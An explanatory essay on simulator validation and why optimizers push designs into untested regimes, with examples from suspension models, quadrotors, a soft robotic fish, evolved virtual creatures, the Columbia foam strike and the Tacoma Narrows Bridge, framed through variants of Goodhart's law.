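# Why optimizers move into regimes where their simulators were never validated

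## What does it mean to say that a simulator has been validated?

A simulator is a program that predicts how a physical system would behave. Some simulators solve physical equations, such as the equations for air flowing over a wing. Others are statistical models, often neural networks, that learn a system's behaviour from recorded data. Engineers use both kinds to compare designs before building them, and robotics researchers use them to train robots without wearing out the hardware. Very often the designs to try are chosen by an optimizer, a procedure such as an evolutionary algorithm or gradient descent that picks the candidate with the best predicted score. These searches tend to finish at speeds, shapes or loads where nobody has compared the simulator with the real system. This matters because such a comparison establishes less than the word "validated" suggests.

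One prototype car can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to the National Research Council's *Model Validation and Prediction* (2012), so manufacturers would rather test its suspension by driving a simulated car over a simulated pothole. The simulator takes inputs such as the vehicle's mass, damping and tyre properties, and calculates the forces on the suspension over time. Its fidelity is how much of the real suspension's behaviour it reproduces, and how accurately. A version that treats the tyre as a simple spring has lower fidelity than one that computes how the rubber deforms. If each run takes hours, engineers may fit a surrogate, a faster model that approximates the simulator's outputs, to a few dozen runs and search the surrogate instead. An optimizer can then try thousands of combinations of springs and dampers and keep the one with the lowest predicted peak force. In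 a car with electronically controlled dampers, it might search for a policy, a rule for adjusting the dampers in response to sensor measurements.

### Verification, validation and three kinds of error

Validating a simulator means testing whether its equations are the right ones, which only experiments can show. Roy and Oberkampf (2012), in *Validation*, define it as the quantitative assessment of a model relative to experimental observations. Verification is a separate check that the program solves its equations correctly, and a simulator can pass it perfectly and still fail validation.

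The National Research Council's teaching example is a ball dropped from a tower and timed with an error of about 0.1 seconds. A simulator of the fall that includes only gravity can go wrong in three ways. If its time steps are too long, the computed fall differs from the true solution of the equation. This is numerical error, and shorter steps reduce it. If someone enters the wrong value for the acceleration of gravity, the simulator has parameter error. Because the equation leaves out air resistance, the simulator has model-form error, which can't be removed by adding computing power or measuring gravity more carefully.

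Validation tests can miss model-form error when its effect is smaller than the measurement error. For a softball with a typical drag coefficient of 0.5 dropped from 10 metres, the standard drag formula gives a fall time about 0.03 seconds longer than the gravity-only simulator predicts. The timing error is three times as large, so a few drops from that height would not reveal the difference. From 100 metres, the difference is about 0.9 seconds.

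A common way to write all this down, which the National Research Council also uses, treats each measurement as a sum:

y(x) = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here x stands for the conditions of the experiment (drop height, for example), θ for the simulator's adjustable parameters, η for the simulator's output, δ for the discrepancy that remains even with the best parameter values, and ε for measurement noise. The discrepancy δ, or model-form error, depends on x, so experiments reveal its value only at the conditions tested.

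The equation also shows why calibration, the adjustment of θ until the simulator agrees with the data, cannot replace validation. A wrong θ can compensate for part of δ. An engineer who tuned gravity to match the softball's fall from 60 metres would arrive at about 7.8 metres per second squared instead of the true 9.8. The simulator would then match that test exactly but predict a fall time nearly 0.4 seconds too short from 100 metres. Roy and Oberkampf therefore treat a calibrated model as a new model whose accuracy must still be assessed against new data.

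Roy and Oberkampf (2011), in *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing*, estimate each kind of error for a hypersonic wind tunnel in which the air must stay above 80 kelvin or it may condense and damage the physical models being tested. A single run of the simulator predicts 85.3 kelvin. Numerical error adds an uncertainty of ±0.86 kelvin, and model-form error adds ±3.27 kelvin. When the uncertain inputs are also included, the chance of falling below 80 kelvin could be as high as 25 percent. The experimental data are synthetic, so these numbers only illustrate the method. However, Roy and Oberkampf report that in their limited testing on other problems, model-form uncertainty has been a dominant contributor to the total uncertainty, even for relatively accurate models.

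### The validation domain

William Oberkampf, a consulting engineer, explains validation in *Simulation Predictions Within the Validation Domain* (2023), a conversation published by the engineering simulation association NAFEMS. He uses the word to mean only an assessment of a model's accuracy, not a judgment that the model is good, bad or adequate. In his account, each experiment is one point in a space whose dimensions are all the simulator's inputs, such as temperatures, loads, material properties and geometry. At that point, engineers know how far the prediction was from the measurement. The validation domain is the region that the points cover.

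Definitions of validation vary. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines the "domain of validation" as the region where the simulator's responses "compare favorably" with the reference data, which makes good agreement part of the definition. Oberkampf's neutral sense is safer, because a favourable comparison for one purpose may be useless for another. The National Research Council goes further and finds that calling a model "validated" without qualification cannot be justified. A proper statement has to name the quantity predicted, the accuracy and the range of conditions.

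Inside the domain, engineers run the simulator at the new point, rather than interpolating between test results, and assume that its error there resembles the error at nearby tests. Oberkampf warns against assuming that the error is constant. Every simulator rests on approximations, for example that a beam bends only slightly or that a flow is smooth, and these hold better in some parts of the space than in others. In a study recounted by the National Research Council, Bayarri and colleagues compared a suspension simulator with a real car on a test track. The engineers found the discrepancy acceptable along the stretch of road they analysed, except for a spike at the pothole, which was the event the simulator existed to predict.

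The limits of the domain can also be hard to identify. In the ball-drop example, the experimenters drop a basketball, a baseball and a bowling ball from up to 60 metres and want a prediction for a softball at 100 metres. The height is outside the tested range. On a plot of radius against density, the softball falls within the triangle formed by the three tested balls, so it might count as inside the domain in those respects. But its surface texture also differs from theirs, and the simulator has no input for texture. A case can therefore be within the domain on every variable used to define it, yet outside because of a variable that was left out. The council calls adjusting predictions for this sort of extrapolation an open problem.

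### Why the tests cluster around ordinary conditions

No one can test a simulator at every combination of inputs. The suspension study had nine inputs, which give 512 combinations even if each takes only a low and a high value. Bayarri and colleagues ran the simulator at 65 combinations chosen to spread over the input space, and drove the real car over the track seven times under nearly the same conditions. Without these repeats, they could not have told the simulator's error from the scatter of the measurements. The National Research Council argues that knowing reality well at a few points is often better than knowing it vaguely at many, so good experimental practice concentrates the tests at a few points.

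Cost and danger also concentrate validation data in normal operation. A test near a machine's limits may destroy the machine or hurt someone, whereas a test of normal operation may need only the logs that the operator already keeps. Experiments designed for validation are ideal, but Roy and Oberkampf note that engineers more often have to use existing data from the literature or a company database. Test facilities can also limit which conditions are covered. *Uncertainties in Predictions of Material Performance* (King, Arsenlis and colleagues, 2012) describes this problem for nuclear reactors, where operators want to know how steel will hold up after decades of neutron bombardment. An irradiation experiment can take up to seven years, and existing reactors cannot deliver the highest doses of interest in a reasonable time. Researchers therefore also bombard samples with ion beams, which do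 comparable damage in days. This produces plenty of data, but with a different particle and at damage rates hundreds of times higher than in a reactor.

According to Boeing slides for the CFD 2030 Integration Committee (2021), a group concerned with the future of airflow simulation, engineers have calibrated airflow simulators only in relatively small regions of the flight envelope: high-speed cruise, and slow flight at ordinary attitudes with moderate flap settings. The usual equations for turbulence work well in these regions, but they do not reliably predict flow that separates from the wing, as it does near a stall. Because the simulators were tested where their errors are small, a reader who sees only the validation results will overestimate their overall accuracy. Researchers have made significant progress towards predicting an airliner's maximum lift as accurately as certification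 flight tests, though work remains, according to a NASA memorandum of 2025.

### What engineers do outside the domain

Oberkampf remarks in the NAFEMS conversation that large extrapolations are much more common than engineers think. Official advice allows extrapolation, but with caution. NAFEMS's *validation domain* entry summarises the standards of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers as requiring either extra uncertainty or new experiments before anyone trusts a calculation beyond the domain. NASA permits extrapolation within the simulator's "limits", the broadest bounds within which the program still produces results. Those bounds can lie far outside the validation domain, so the program can run normally and give an answer that nobody has checked.

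To decide how much uncertainty to add to a prediction outside the tested conditions, Roy and Oberkampf propose fitting a trend to the errors at the tested points and extending it. In their example, which uses hypothetical data, a simulator of a nozzle disagrees with experiments by 23 to 29 newtons of thrust at pressures between 1 and 3 megapascals. Extended to 6 megapascals, the fitted line gives an error of 35.6 newtons, and a margin for the uncertainty of the fit brings the total to 45.3. This is more honest than the usual practice of ignoring the error or tuning it away, but it assumes that the error keeps following the trend. That assumption may fail in their wind tunnel example. The tests run from 7 to 12 megapascals, and the errors shrink slightly as pressure rises, so the fitted error at the operating pressure of 20 megapascals is smaller than at any tested point, and only the added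 margin raises it above them. But the air along the tunnel wall flows smoothly at the tested pressures and may be turbulent at 20 megapascals. Roy and Oberkampf treat the state of that air layer as a separate uncertain input, which they could do because they already knew about the possible change; a trend fitted to the smooth-flow tests would not have revealed it. A prediction outside the tested conditions is therefore an estimate, and they write that making one means one must "conceptually abandon the notion of assessment of model accuracy."

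There is still a respectable case for extrapolating. *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues, 2014) points out that most physical simulators combine highly reliable theory, such as the conservation of mass and energy, with less reliable fitted parts, such as a formula for how a material stretches. Because the theory holds beyond the test data, the whole simulator can reasonably be used outside the conditions in which it was tested, provided each fitted part stays within the range where that part was tested. Extrapolation of this sort succeeded in the suspension study. The team assumed that a new type of vehicle would show the same pattern of error as the old one, and when the new vehicle was driven on the track, the corrected predictions were considerably closer than the uncorrected ones. But the new vehicle was similar enough in design to share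 the old one's computer representation. Further from the tested conditions, King and colleagues warn, physics that played no part in the tests may appear.

The best-known real case of extrapolation is from the last flight of the space shuttle *Columbia*, in 2003. A piece of foam had struck the shuttle, and engineers used a program called Crater to estimate how deeply it would have cut into the heat-resistant tiles. According to the report of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), the foam's density, speed and ratio of length to diameter were all within Crater's validated ranges, but its diameter was 6 inches and the validated range ended at 2. *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*, by Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues, puts the foam at 400 times the size for which the program had been validated. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The engineers discounted this, partly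 because the program ignored the tile's tougher lower layer and partly because it had overestimated the damage in tests with small projectiles. In the second reason, they applied an error measured inside the validated domain to a case far outside it. The fatal damage turned out to be to the wing's leading edge, so the accident did not prove Crater's tile prediction right, but it did lead NASA to write its standard.

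### Simulators learned from data

Developers of a learned simulator usually check it differently, by training the model on part of the recorded data and measuring its error on the rest, the held-out data. This detects a model that has only memorised its training examples, but it does not widen the range of conditions tested, because the held-out data come from the same recordings. If a fleet of cars logged a million miles of ordinary road, the held-out miles are ordinary road too, and a tiny error on them does not show whether the model would be accurate for a kerb struck at motorway speed.

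Oliver and colleagues point out that when any model agrees with observations, this shows that it can predict the observed quantities under the conditions of the observations. They add that statistical corrections should not be used in situations where nobody can train and test them. They had in mind fitted terms inside a physical simulator, but a simulator learned entirely from data is fitted throughout. Unless its designers have built a conservation law into it, it has no reliable theory to support its predictions beyond the conditions covered by its data.

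In all these cases a person chose the conditions and could at least ask how far they were from the nearest experiment. An optimizer chooses candidates by their predicted score, which does not account for that distance unless someone adds a penalty for it. The simulator returns a number for every candidate within its limits, even one far from any experiment. Roboticists call the difference between a solution's behaviour in simulation and in the real system the reality gap. The errors measured in validation are a fair guide to this gap if the optimizer's solutions resemble the test conditions.

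## Why does an optimizer leave the range where the simulator was checked?

The solutions that an optimizer returns often don't resemble the test conditions, and the reason lies in the predicted score that it maximizes. This score is a sum:

Ŝ(x) = S(x) + e(x)

Here x is a candidate, S(x) is the score it would get in reality, and e(x) is the simulator's error, which is positive when the predicted score is too high. This error combines model-form, parameter and numerical error. A candidate can rank first because S(x) is high or because e(x) is high, since a one-point increase in either raises the predicted score by one point.

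A search that climbs by small steps stops only where the slope of the predicted score is zero, that is, where S′(x) + e′(x) = 0, with S the real score and e the amount by which the simulator overestimates it. At the best real design S′ is zero, so if e is still increasing there, the predicted score is increasing too and the search continues past that design. It stops where one more step would reduce the real score by as much as it increases the overestimate.

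Choosing the option with the highest estimate favours overestimates, even if the simulator has no overall bias towards them. In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) show that the chosen option should be expected to be worth less than its estimate, even when the estimates are right on average. In their example, quoted on the EA Forum, three options are each worth zero, and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is too high by 0.85 on average.

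Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of this for robot policies. They consider a team that doesn't know the robot's exact masses or friction coefficients, draws several plausible sets of values, and picks the policy π with the best average score Ĵ(π) over those sets. Averaged over all the sets the team might have drawn,

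E[max Ĵ(π)] ≥ max E[Ĵ(π)]

The left side is the score the team expects to see for its chosen policy, and the right side is the score of the policy that is best on average. Suppose a floor is equally likely to be slippery or rough. One policy scores 10 on the slippery floor and 0 on the rough one, and another does the reverse, so each averages 5. A team that trains on one randomly drawn floor will always find a policy that scores 10 on that floor. The proof covers only errors in parameter values, and it assumes that the real robot comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones. Model-form error is not guaranteed to average out.

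An optimizer's winner tends to come from outside the validation domain partly because the simulator's errors tend to be larger there. Suppose 1,010 candidates all have a true score of zero. The simulator's errors average zero for all of them, but have a standard deviation of 0.1 for the 1,000 candidates inside the domain and 1 for the ten outside it. The best predicted score among the thousand will be about 0.32, and the chance that at least one of the ten beats it is about 99 percent. So the one percent of candidates outside the domain supply nearly all the winners. In practice, errors outside the domain also often make candidates look better than they are.

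### A local trend has its maximum at the edge

The simplest example comes from a teaching note by the mathematician Cherkaev, *Role of a modelling error an optimization problem*. A response f depends on a quantity x that usually lies between A and B. Within that interval, the straight line f₁ = ax describes the response adequately. But a rising line has no highest point, so a search for the x that gives the greatest response moves x out of the interval and stops only when x reaches some limit.

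In an invented example, the real response is x − x²/20 and the tests cover x from 0 to 1. Within that range, the line f₁ = x is wrong by at most 0.05, or about 5 percent, which many engineers would accept. If the optimizer can choose any x up to 20, it chooses 20, where the line predicts a response of 20 but the real response is zero. The best choice is x = 10, where the real response is 5.

Cherkaev also warns against the obvious fix of keeping the line and capping x at an arbitrary value. In the invented case, holding x to the tested interval would secure a response of 0.95 but give up the other four. Cherkaev advises improving the model instead.

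A linear score of several variables has its maximum at a corner of the allowed region, where every variable is at a limit. A curved formula that keeps rising can also have its maximum there. In *Use of empirical/semi-empirical methods in computational design*, Mason (2017) recalls a project at Virginia Tech that optimized a large transport aircraft three times, each time with a different published formula for wing weight. At low cruising speeds, two of the three designs reached the team's limit of 25 on aspect ratio, the ratio of a wing's span to its average width, which is around 10 for airliners. Mason remarks that all the formulas might be useful for analysis, but that the differences between them grow when an optimizer uses them.

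He has a similar story about landing gear. Two formulas predicted the same gear weight for a planned Airbus of just under a million pounds, but as aircraft size increased, the gear's share of total weight rose in one formula and fell in the other. An engineer who compared them only at that size would have seen no difference, while an optimizer would have followed the trend in whichever formula it was given.

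### What simulators leave out is often a cost

A simulator that predicts a rising line overestimates performance at large values only if the real curve bends below that line. It often does, because the physics missing from a simulator is often a source of loss. People who build a simulator start with what makes the machine work, such as a rotor's thrust or a motor's torque, and they can leave out losses that are negligible in ordinary use. Many of those losses grow steeply towards the extremes.

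Drag is the standard example. *NeuroBEM* (Bauersfeld, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the model used in several well-known simulators of quadrotors, drones with four rotors. In this model, each rotor's thrust is proportional to the square of its rotation speed, with a constant that engineers typically measure on a static test stand. This is a good approximation when the drone hovers. But it ignores how the drone's motion through the air changes the thrust, and it neglects induced drag, the main source of drag for quadrotors, although some versions add a simple correction. The resulting bias increases with the drone's speed. If a neglected drag force rose with the square of speed and equalled 1 percent of the thrust at 2 metres per second, it would equal 81 percent of that thrust at 18 metres per second, the top speed in the paper's test flights. An optimizer searching for the fastest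 lap would move toward the high speeds at which the omission matters most.

Motor limits are just as easy to leave out. A spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes its supply, so the torque it can deliver falls at high speed. In *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained running policies for a 36.5-kilogram four-legged robot with several models of its motors. The crudest model allowed full torque at any speed up to the maximum, and the policy trained on it learned to depend on torque that the hardware cannot produce. In a second simulator with realistic limits, that policy reached 11.0 metres per second, while the policy trained on the most detailed motor model reached 12.4. It also did 21 percent worse on a measure of how much the body pitched and rolled. Both comparisons were made in simulation, so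 they isolate the effect of the missing limit and don't measure the reality gap. The policy trained on the detailed model later ran at 11.65 metres per second outdoors.

Simulators often leave out strength because a separate program calculates it. Drela (1998), in *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, asked an optimizer to minimize the drag of a wing section for a human-powered aircraft, with 40 adjustable shape parameters and no constraint on the geometry. The section soon became too thin to build, because the airflow program had no term for strength and thinness brought only benefits. Drela calls this result entirely expected and blames this kind of failure on how the engineer poses the problem, not on the optimization technique. That seems right, since the predicted drag may have been accurate. But a missing constraint affects the search just as a missing force does, because the predicted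 score leaves out something that would count against the real design.

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) also lists wear, material fatigue and the drop in battery voltage under load among the things that robot simulators commonly ignore or simplify. All three make the real robot perform worse than the simulated one. This may explain a 2010 hypothesis by roboticists, recounted in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), that the fittest solutions in simulation often rely on poorly simulated phenomena.

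Simulators learned from data can miss drawbacks for a different reason, because people mostly record what works. Venetos, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Citrine Informatics*, a description of one company's software for discovering materials, that researchers rarely investigate materials that perform poorly. A model trained on their results has few failures to learn from.

### Most of the allowed space is untested

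The reachable set is all the candidates and conditions that an optimizer can propose or bring about. As the number of variables grows, the tested share of this set shrinks quickly. Suppose the tests cover the middle 80 percent of each variable's allowed range. With one variable, 80 percent of the reachable set lies inside the tested region. With nine, the number of inputs in the suspension study, the share is 0.8⁹, or about 13 percent. With 40, as in Drela's wing section, it is about one part in 7,500. These figures overstate the tested share because they assume that the tests fill the whole region, and a few dozen experiments can't fill a region with nine dimensions.

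A random search would therefore spend most of its time outside the range where the simulator was checked, even if no simulator error led it there. Coverage can be poor in small problems too. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) reports that only 12.8 percent of the velocity commands used to train a walking policy were near one of the 21 commands in the recorded data.

Extra variables also let a search adjust details too fine for anyone to have thought of testing. After Drela added constraints on thickness and a few other features, using more shape parameters lowered drag at the one flight condition in the score, but the low drag held over an ever narrower range of conditions around it. The optimizer had added a small bump to the wing section where the airflow separated from the surface in that condition. With six conditions in the score, it produced six bumps. Drela judged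 the sections optimized for one and two conditions worse in practice than the one he had designed by traditional methods in 1987. The cause was too few conditions in the score, and the simulator's accuracy was not in question. Still, the example shows that 40 or 90 parameters allow many solutions that no engineer would have drawn, and so would not have tested.

### The score does not show the boundary

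The predicted score usually changes smoothly across the edge of the validation domain, because the same equations apply on both sides. The score therefore gives an optimizer no sign that it has left the domain.

A simulator can omit even an absolute physical limit. Mason gives the example of small-disturbance theory, a simplified treatment of airflow whose equations can predict suction stronger than a vacuum, which is impossible, unless a programmer adds a limit. Suction on the upper surface of a wing lifts it, so maximizing lift can push the search toward these impossible values. In Mason's words, numerical optimization "will find any weakness in your model and exploit it". He mentions that the engineer Rafi Haftka turned this into a method called antioptimization, which deliberately uses an optimizer to find a model's weaknesses.

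The usual accuracy figures don't show the people running a search how unreliable a simulator may be outside the range where it was checked. Venetos and colleagues write that standard measures overstate how well a learned model extrapolates and correlate poorly with its ability to pick out the best candidates. Their company sells software meant to deal with this, so they have an interest in the claim. But one would expect the overstatement, because held-out test data usually come from the same range as the training data.

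### A robotic fish

Several of these causes appear together in a soft robotic fish built at ETH Zurich. Its single motor pulls on two tendons, which bend a flexible tail from side to side. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (Maloney, Ramchandani et al., 2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to train a policy for steering the fish to a target. Training takes millions of trials, too many for a simulator that computes the swirling water in detail, so the team used a faster one. It calculates the force on each part of the body only from how that part is moving at that instant, so the simulated fish leaves no wake.

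The team fitted this fluid model's 15 coefficients to recordings of the real fish beating its tail at 1 to 4 hertz (beats per second). As with the softball in the previous section, the fitted values compensated for missing physics. A real fin produces thrust by shedding vortices, which the model cannot represent, so two of the fin's coefficients came out more than ten times as large as the head's.

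In the model, thrust depends on the speed v of the tail, which follows from the amplitude A and the frequency f of its stroke:

v = A · 2πf, with thrust proportional to v²

A tail that swings 8 centimetres to either side once a second reaches a peak speed of 0.5 metres per second. A tail that swings 1 centimetre to either side eight times a second reaches the same peak speed, and the simulator computes the same thrust for both. A real fish swims with large, visible strokes, and the team expected that the small, fast flutter would not work in water.

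When a policy controlled the motor angle directly, training converged on the flutter. The formula by itself only makes the two strokes equal. The flutter probably did better because the tail's shape limits the amplitude, while nothing in the formula limits the frequency, so beating faster always brings more thrust. According to Maloney and colleagues, capping the motor's speed does not help, because the policy reaches the same speed with a smaller amplitude and a higher frequency.

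The team solved this by taking away the policy's direct control of the motor. Instead, the policy sets six parameters of a trajectory generator, a small program that produces a smooth, repeating tail movement with a hard limit on its frequency. The team set that limit to match the range of the recordings. With the frequency capped, the only way to swim faster is to make larger strokes, and the policy can no longer produce the flutter.

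To see which frequencies each policy used, the team split the tail's velocity into its component frequencies and calculated how much of the power (velocity squared) was below 4 hertz.

| Tail motion | Velocity power below 4 Hz |
|---|---|
| Real fish, recordings used to fit the fluid model | 92% |
| Simulated fish, direct control of the motor | 44% |
| Simulated fish, direct control with a smoothing filter, swimming forward | 93% |
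| Simulated fish, direct control with a smoothing filter, gait reversed | 68% |
| Simulated fish, frequency-limited generator | 97% |
| Real fish, frequency-limited generator | 62% |

Most engineers would try a smoothing filter as the first fix, and it nearly works. But it weakens fast commands without forbidding them, and when the gait reversed, almost a third of the power fell outside the range. The 62 percent figure for the real fish is a lower bound because of how the sensor sampled the motion. It also reflects the team's mistake of setting the ceiling to 6 hertz on the real fish after training with 4, which made every commanded frequency 1.5 times too high. Correcting for this gives 77 percent, and Maloney and colleagues do not explain the rest.

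In an outdoor pool, the fish with the generator came within 5 centimetres of 11 of 22 stationary targets and within 20 centimetres of 13. The team placed the targets by hand, so these counts aren't a success rate for targets in general. Still, the policy could steer the fish, even though it had trained with no wake and with a simulated motor far stiffer and quicker than the real one.

The unconstrained policy never swam in water, so it is unknown whether the flutter would have failed. Maloney and colleagues say only that they have no way to judge the simulator's thrust predictions outside the range of the recordings. The three simulated policies also trained with different fluid fits and motor models, so the comparison was not a controlled experiment. The percentages are decent evidence that an unconstrained search left the range in which the team had checked the simulator, but they don't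 show how much this would have hurt performance in water. The team explains the result by saying that "anything the model cannot penalize is free reward", but adds that its experiments do not prove this in general.

### Bugs and invalid regimes

The fish simulator gave the flutter a high thrust because it used a formula suited to slow strokes, with no evidence that it held for fast ones. People often say that the optimizer has found a bug in such cases, but the simulator was working as its designers intended.

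Karl Sims's virtual creatures, which he evolved out of connected blocks in the 1990s, show both kinds of failure. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts by researchers, describes the case. Sims's simulator at first calculated movement with Euler's method, which advances in short time steps and treats the rates of change as constant within each step. This worked well for typical motion, but errors accumulated when motion was faster. Some swimming creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, which gave them free energy and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

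Simulation error can grow sharply with speed, as a textbook example shows. The simplest form of Euler's method, applied to a frictionless spring that oscillates f times a second, multiplies the energy by 1 + (2πfh)² at each time step of length h. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a spring that oscillates once a second gains about 4 percent in energy every second. At ten oscillations a second, the energy grows about fiftyfold in the same time. The code is correct in both cases, and someone who tested it only on slow motion would find little wrong.

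Sims's jumping creatures, by contrast, relied on an actual bug. If a creature touched the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way, an error in the collision code threw it into the air.

A programmer can fix a bug for good. When the search has instead left the simulator's valid range, a better method or an extra term extends that range, but the search may then find the next place where the simulator can't be trusted. Lehman and colleagues describe this happening in a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The physicists' energy model was well vetted, but the search found an arrangement with all the atoms at the same point in space. After they patched the model to forbid this, the next search found another arrangement that scored very well but broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

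Some failures fit both descriptions. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved control software for the cable that stops an aircraft as it lands on a carrier. The highest-scoring solutions applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the value rolled over to zero and the program scored it as a perfectly gentle landing. The overflow was a bug, but tests with ordinary braking forces would never have triggered it.

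### When the search stays inside

An optimizer need not leave the tested range if the score peaks inside it and the simulator includes the costs on both sides of the peak, because leaving would not improve the score. Simulator errors then move the optimum only slightly, by about e′/|S″|, the slope of the error divided by the curvature of the real score at its peak. In the invented example, the real response peaks at x = 10 and has a curvature of 0.1. If engineers had tested up to 15 and fitted a curve with the right bend, a remaining error with a slope of 0.02 would move the optimum to 10.2, and the real response would fall from 5 to 4.998.

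A single search can push one variable to an extreme without doing the same to another. Mason's three wing formulas gave different aircraft weights, and with two of them the optimizer pushed the aspect ratio to its limit at low speeds. But with all three, the lightest aircraft cruised at about 0.61 times the speed of sound, well away from either extreme of speed.

Whether an optimizer leaves the checked range also depends on the form of the simulator. Venetos and colleagues use random forests by default, which average the predictions of many decision trees. In the usual version, each tree predicts an average of measured examples, so the forest cannot predict a score higher than the best one in its data. A search that uses the forest therefore gains little by going far from the measurements, whereas a fitted line predicts higher and higher scores as the search follows its upward slope.

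Finally, some errors penalize extremes. Early in the fish project, certain combinations of body mass and fluid coefficients made the simulated fish swim backward when its stroke should have driven it forward. The team noticed this and fixed it by taking the masses from the design drawings. If the same error had affected only a few unusual strokes, an optimizer would have avoided them, and the error would not have made the resulting policy perform worse than predicted. But the optimizer might have missed the best stroke available. Such errors are hard to discover because nobody builds designs that perform badly in simulation.

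## Is this extremal Goodhart or ordinary selection of lucky errors?

When the winner of a simulated search does worse in reality, there are two common explanations. The simulator's errors may vary randomly between candidates, so the search partly selects for lucky errors. Or the simulator may be systematically wrong about the kind of candidate that scores highest. More data of the usual kind will reduce the random errors but may not reduce the systematic ones.

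Extremal Goodhart and the selection of lucky errors are both versions of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern found in past data tends to break down when people start using it "for control purposes." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide such failures into four types. They imagine a decision maker who wants a goal G to be high but can measure only a proxy M, and so accepts only options whose M is above some threshold. For an engineer with a simulator, M is the predicted score and G is the score in reality.

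Regressional Goodhart is the selection of lucky errors. If M is G plus random noise, a candidate with a high M tends to have both a high G and a large positive error. In extremal Goodhart, selection moves into a region where the usual relation between M and G no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, the decision maker's own action changes that relation. Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with different goals, such as a supplier who knows which simulator a customer uses and tunes a product to score well in it. An optimizer that "exploits" a simulator isn't an adversary in this sense, because it only maximizes the score that the engineers gave it.

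### Two forms of extremal Goodhart

Manheim and Garrabrant call the first form model insufficiency. Someone learns a simplified relation that is roughly right in the observed region, and selection then moves to a region where the simplification matters. Their example is a low-degree polynomial, chosen because the higher-order terms are small in the data. Similarly, in the invented response x − x²/20 from the previous section, the squared term is negligible in the tested range but decisive at the point where the optimizer stops. Simple quadrotor simulators that neglect drag are a physical example.

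In the second form, a change in regime, the relation between M and G changes beyond some boundary. In the simplest model, G = M + e₁ when M is at most a, and G = M + e₂ when M is above a. Someone could learn the first equation perfectly and still be wrong when M is above a. The relation can change because a measurement breaks down. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. It can also change because the world works differently beyond the boundary, as when the relation between height and wind speed changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

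Simulators have both kinds of boundary. Robert Feldt's aircraft-braking program is like the wind gauge, because its arithmetic was right until the force became too large for the computer to store. Airflow separating from a wing near a stall is like the atmosphere. But a simulator's boundary usually depends on the inputs, not the score. A wing stalls beyond a certain angle to the air, whatever lift the program predicts, so an optimizer can cross the boundary while the predicted score improves only slightly.

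Repeated tests can reveal model insufficiency, because it causes small errors even inside the tested range, but they may reveal nothing about a change in regime. Air resistance adds 0.03 seconds to a softball's fall from 10 metres. If each timing is uncertain by about 0.1 seconds, a few drops are too few to detect that delay. Averaging 100 drops reduces the uncertainty to 0.01 seconds, which is enough to detect it, provided the timing errors are independent. But engineers could repeat a wind-tunnel test with smooth airflow along the wall any number of times without learning what happens when that flow becomes turbulent.

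### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State, which opened in July 1940 and collapsed that November, is a good example of a change in regime, even though no computer was involved. The model was a theory that engineers worked out on paper, and the optimization pressure came from people who wanted a cheaper bridge.

Engineers used to stiffen the decks of suspension bridges with deep trusses. Austrian engineer Josef Melan's deflection theory showed that the deck and the cables carry vertical loads together, so a long, heavy span needs much less stiffening. *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* (Griggs, 2022) describes the change across three New York bridges, all still in use. The Williamsburg Bridge of 1903, designed by an older method, had trusses 40 feet deep. The Manhattan Bridge of 1909, designed with the new theory, had 25-foot trusses, and the George Washington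 Bridge of 1931 had virtually none.

The state's first design for Tacoma had 25-foot trusses and an estimated cost of $11 million. By most accounts, the federal agency paying for the bridge found this excessive. The consultant Leon Moisseiff proposed replacing the trusses with solid girders 8 feet deep, and the government approved $6.4 million. Three engineers reviewed the new design in 1938. They had no time to check the stresses, but they wrote that the deflection theory had "proven beyond doubt" that only sideways movement in the wind limited how narrow a bridge could be. They thought the span could be even longer. Another reviewer, T. L. Condon, advised the state to consider a wider deck.

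Moisseiff's main span was 350 times as long as its girders were deep, and 72 times as long as it was wide. The Golden Gate Bridge's ratios were 168 and 47, according to STRUCTURE magazine (2018). On 7 November, in a wind of about 42 miles per hour, the deck stopped rising and falling in waves, began twisting by as much as 45 degrees each way, and broke up.

Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff led the official investigation. In *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (1941), they concluded that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces that designers usually considered, including wind, but that criteria for static forces do not necessarily apply to dynamic ones (reprinted in STRUCTURE magazine, 2022). A second board wrote that "forces heretofore not considered became dominant" (quoted by Fuller and Zollman in *Galloping Gertie*).

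Experts still disagree about the details, but the Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* mainly attributes the collapse to torsional flutter, in which the twisting deck altered the airflow around it and the altered airflow twisted the deck further. A simple calculation shows why flutter can appear suddenly. Suppose friction removes 3 percent of the twist in each cycle. If the wind adds 2 percent, the motion dies out. If a more flexible deck lets the wind add 4 percent, the twist grows by about 1 percent per cycle. At the 12 cycles per minute observed on the day of the collapse, it would double about every six minutes. A theory of static loads includes neither percentage, so its predictions look equally good whether the twist dies out or grows.

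Change in regime seems the better label for this, because a disturbance that had died out on stiffer bridges now grew. One could also call it model insufficiency, since the theory had always simplified the effect of wind on bridge decks.

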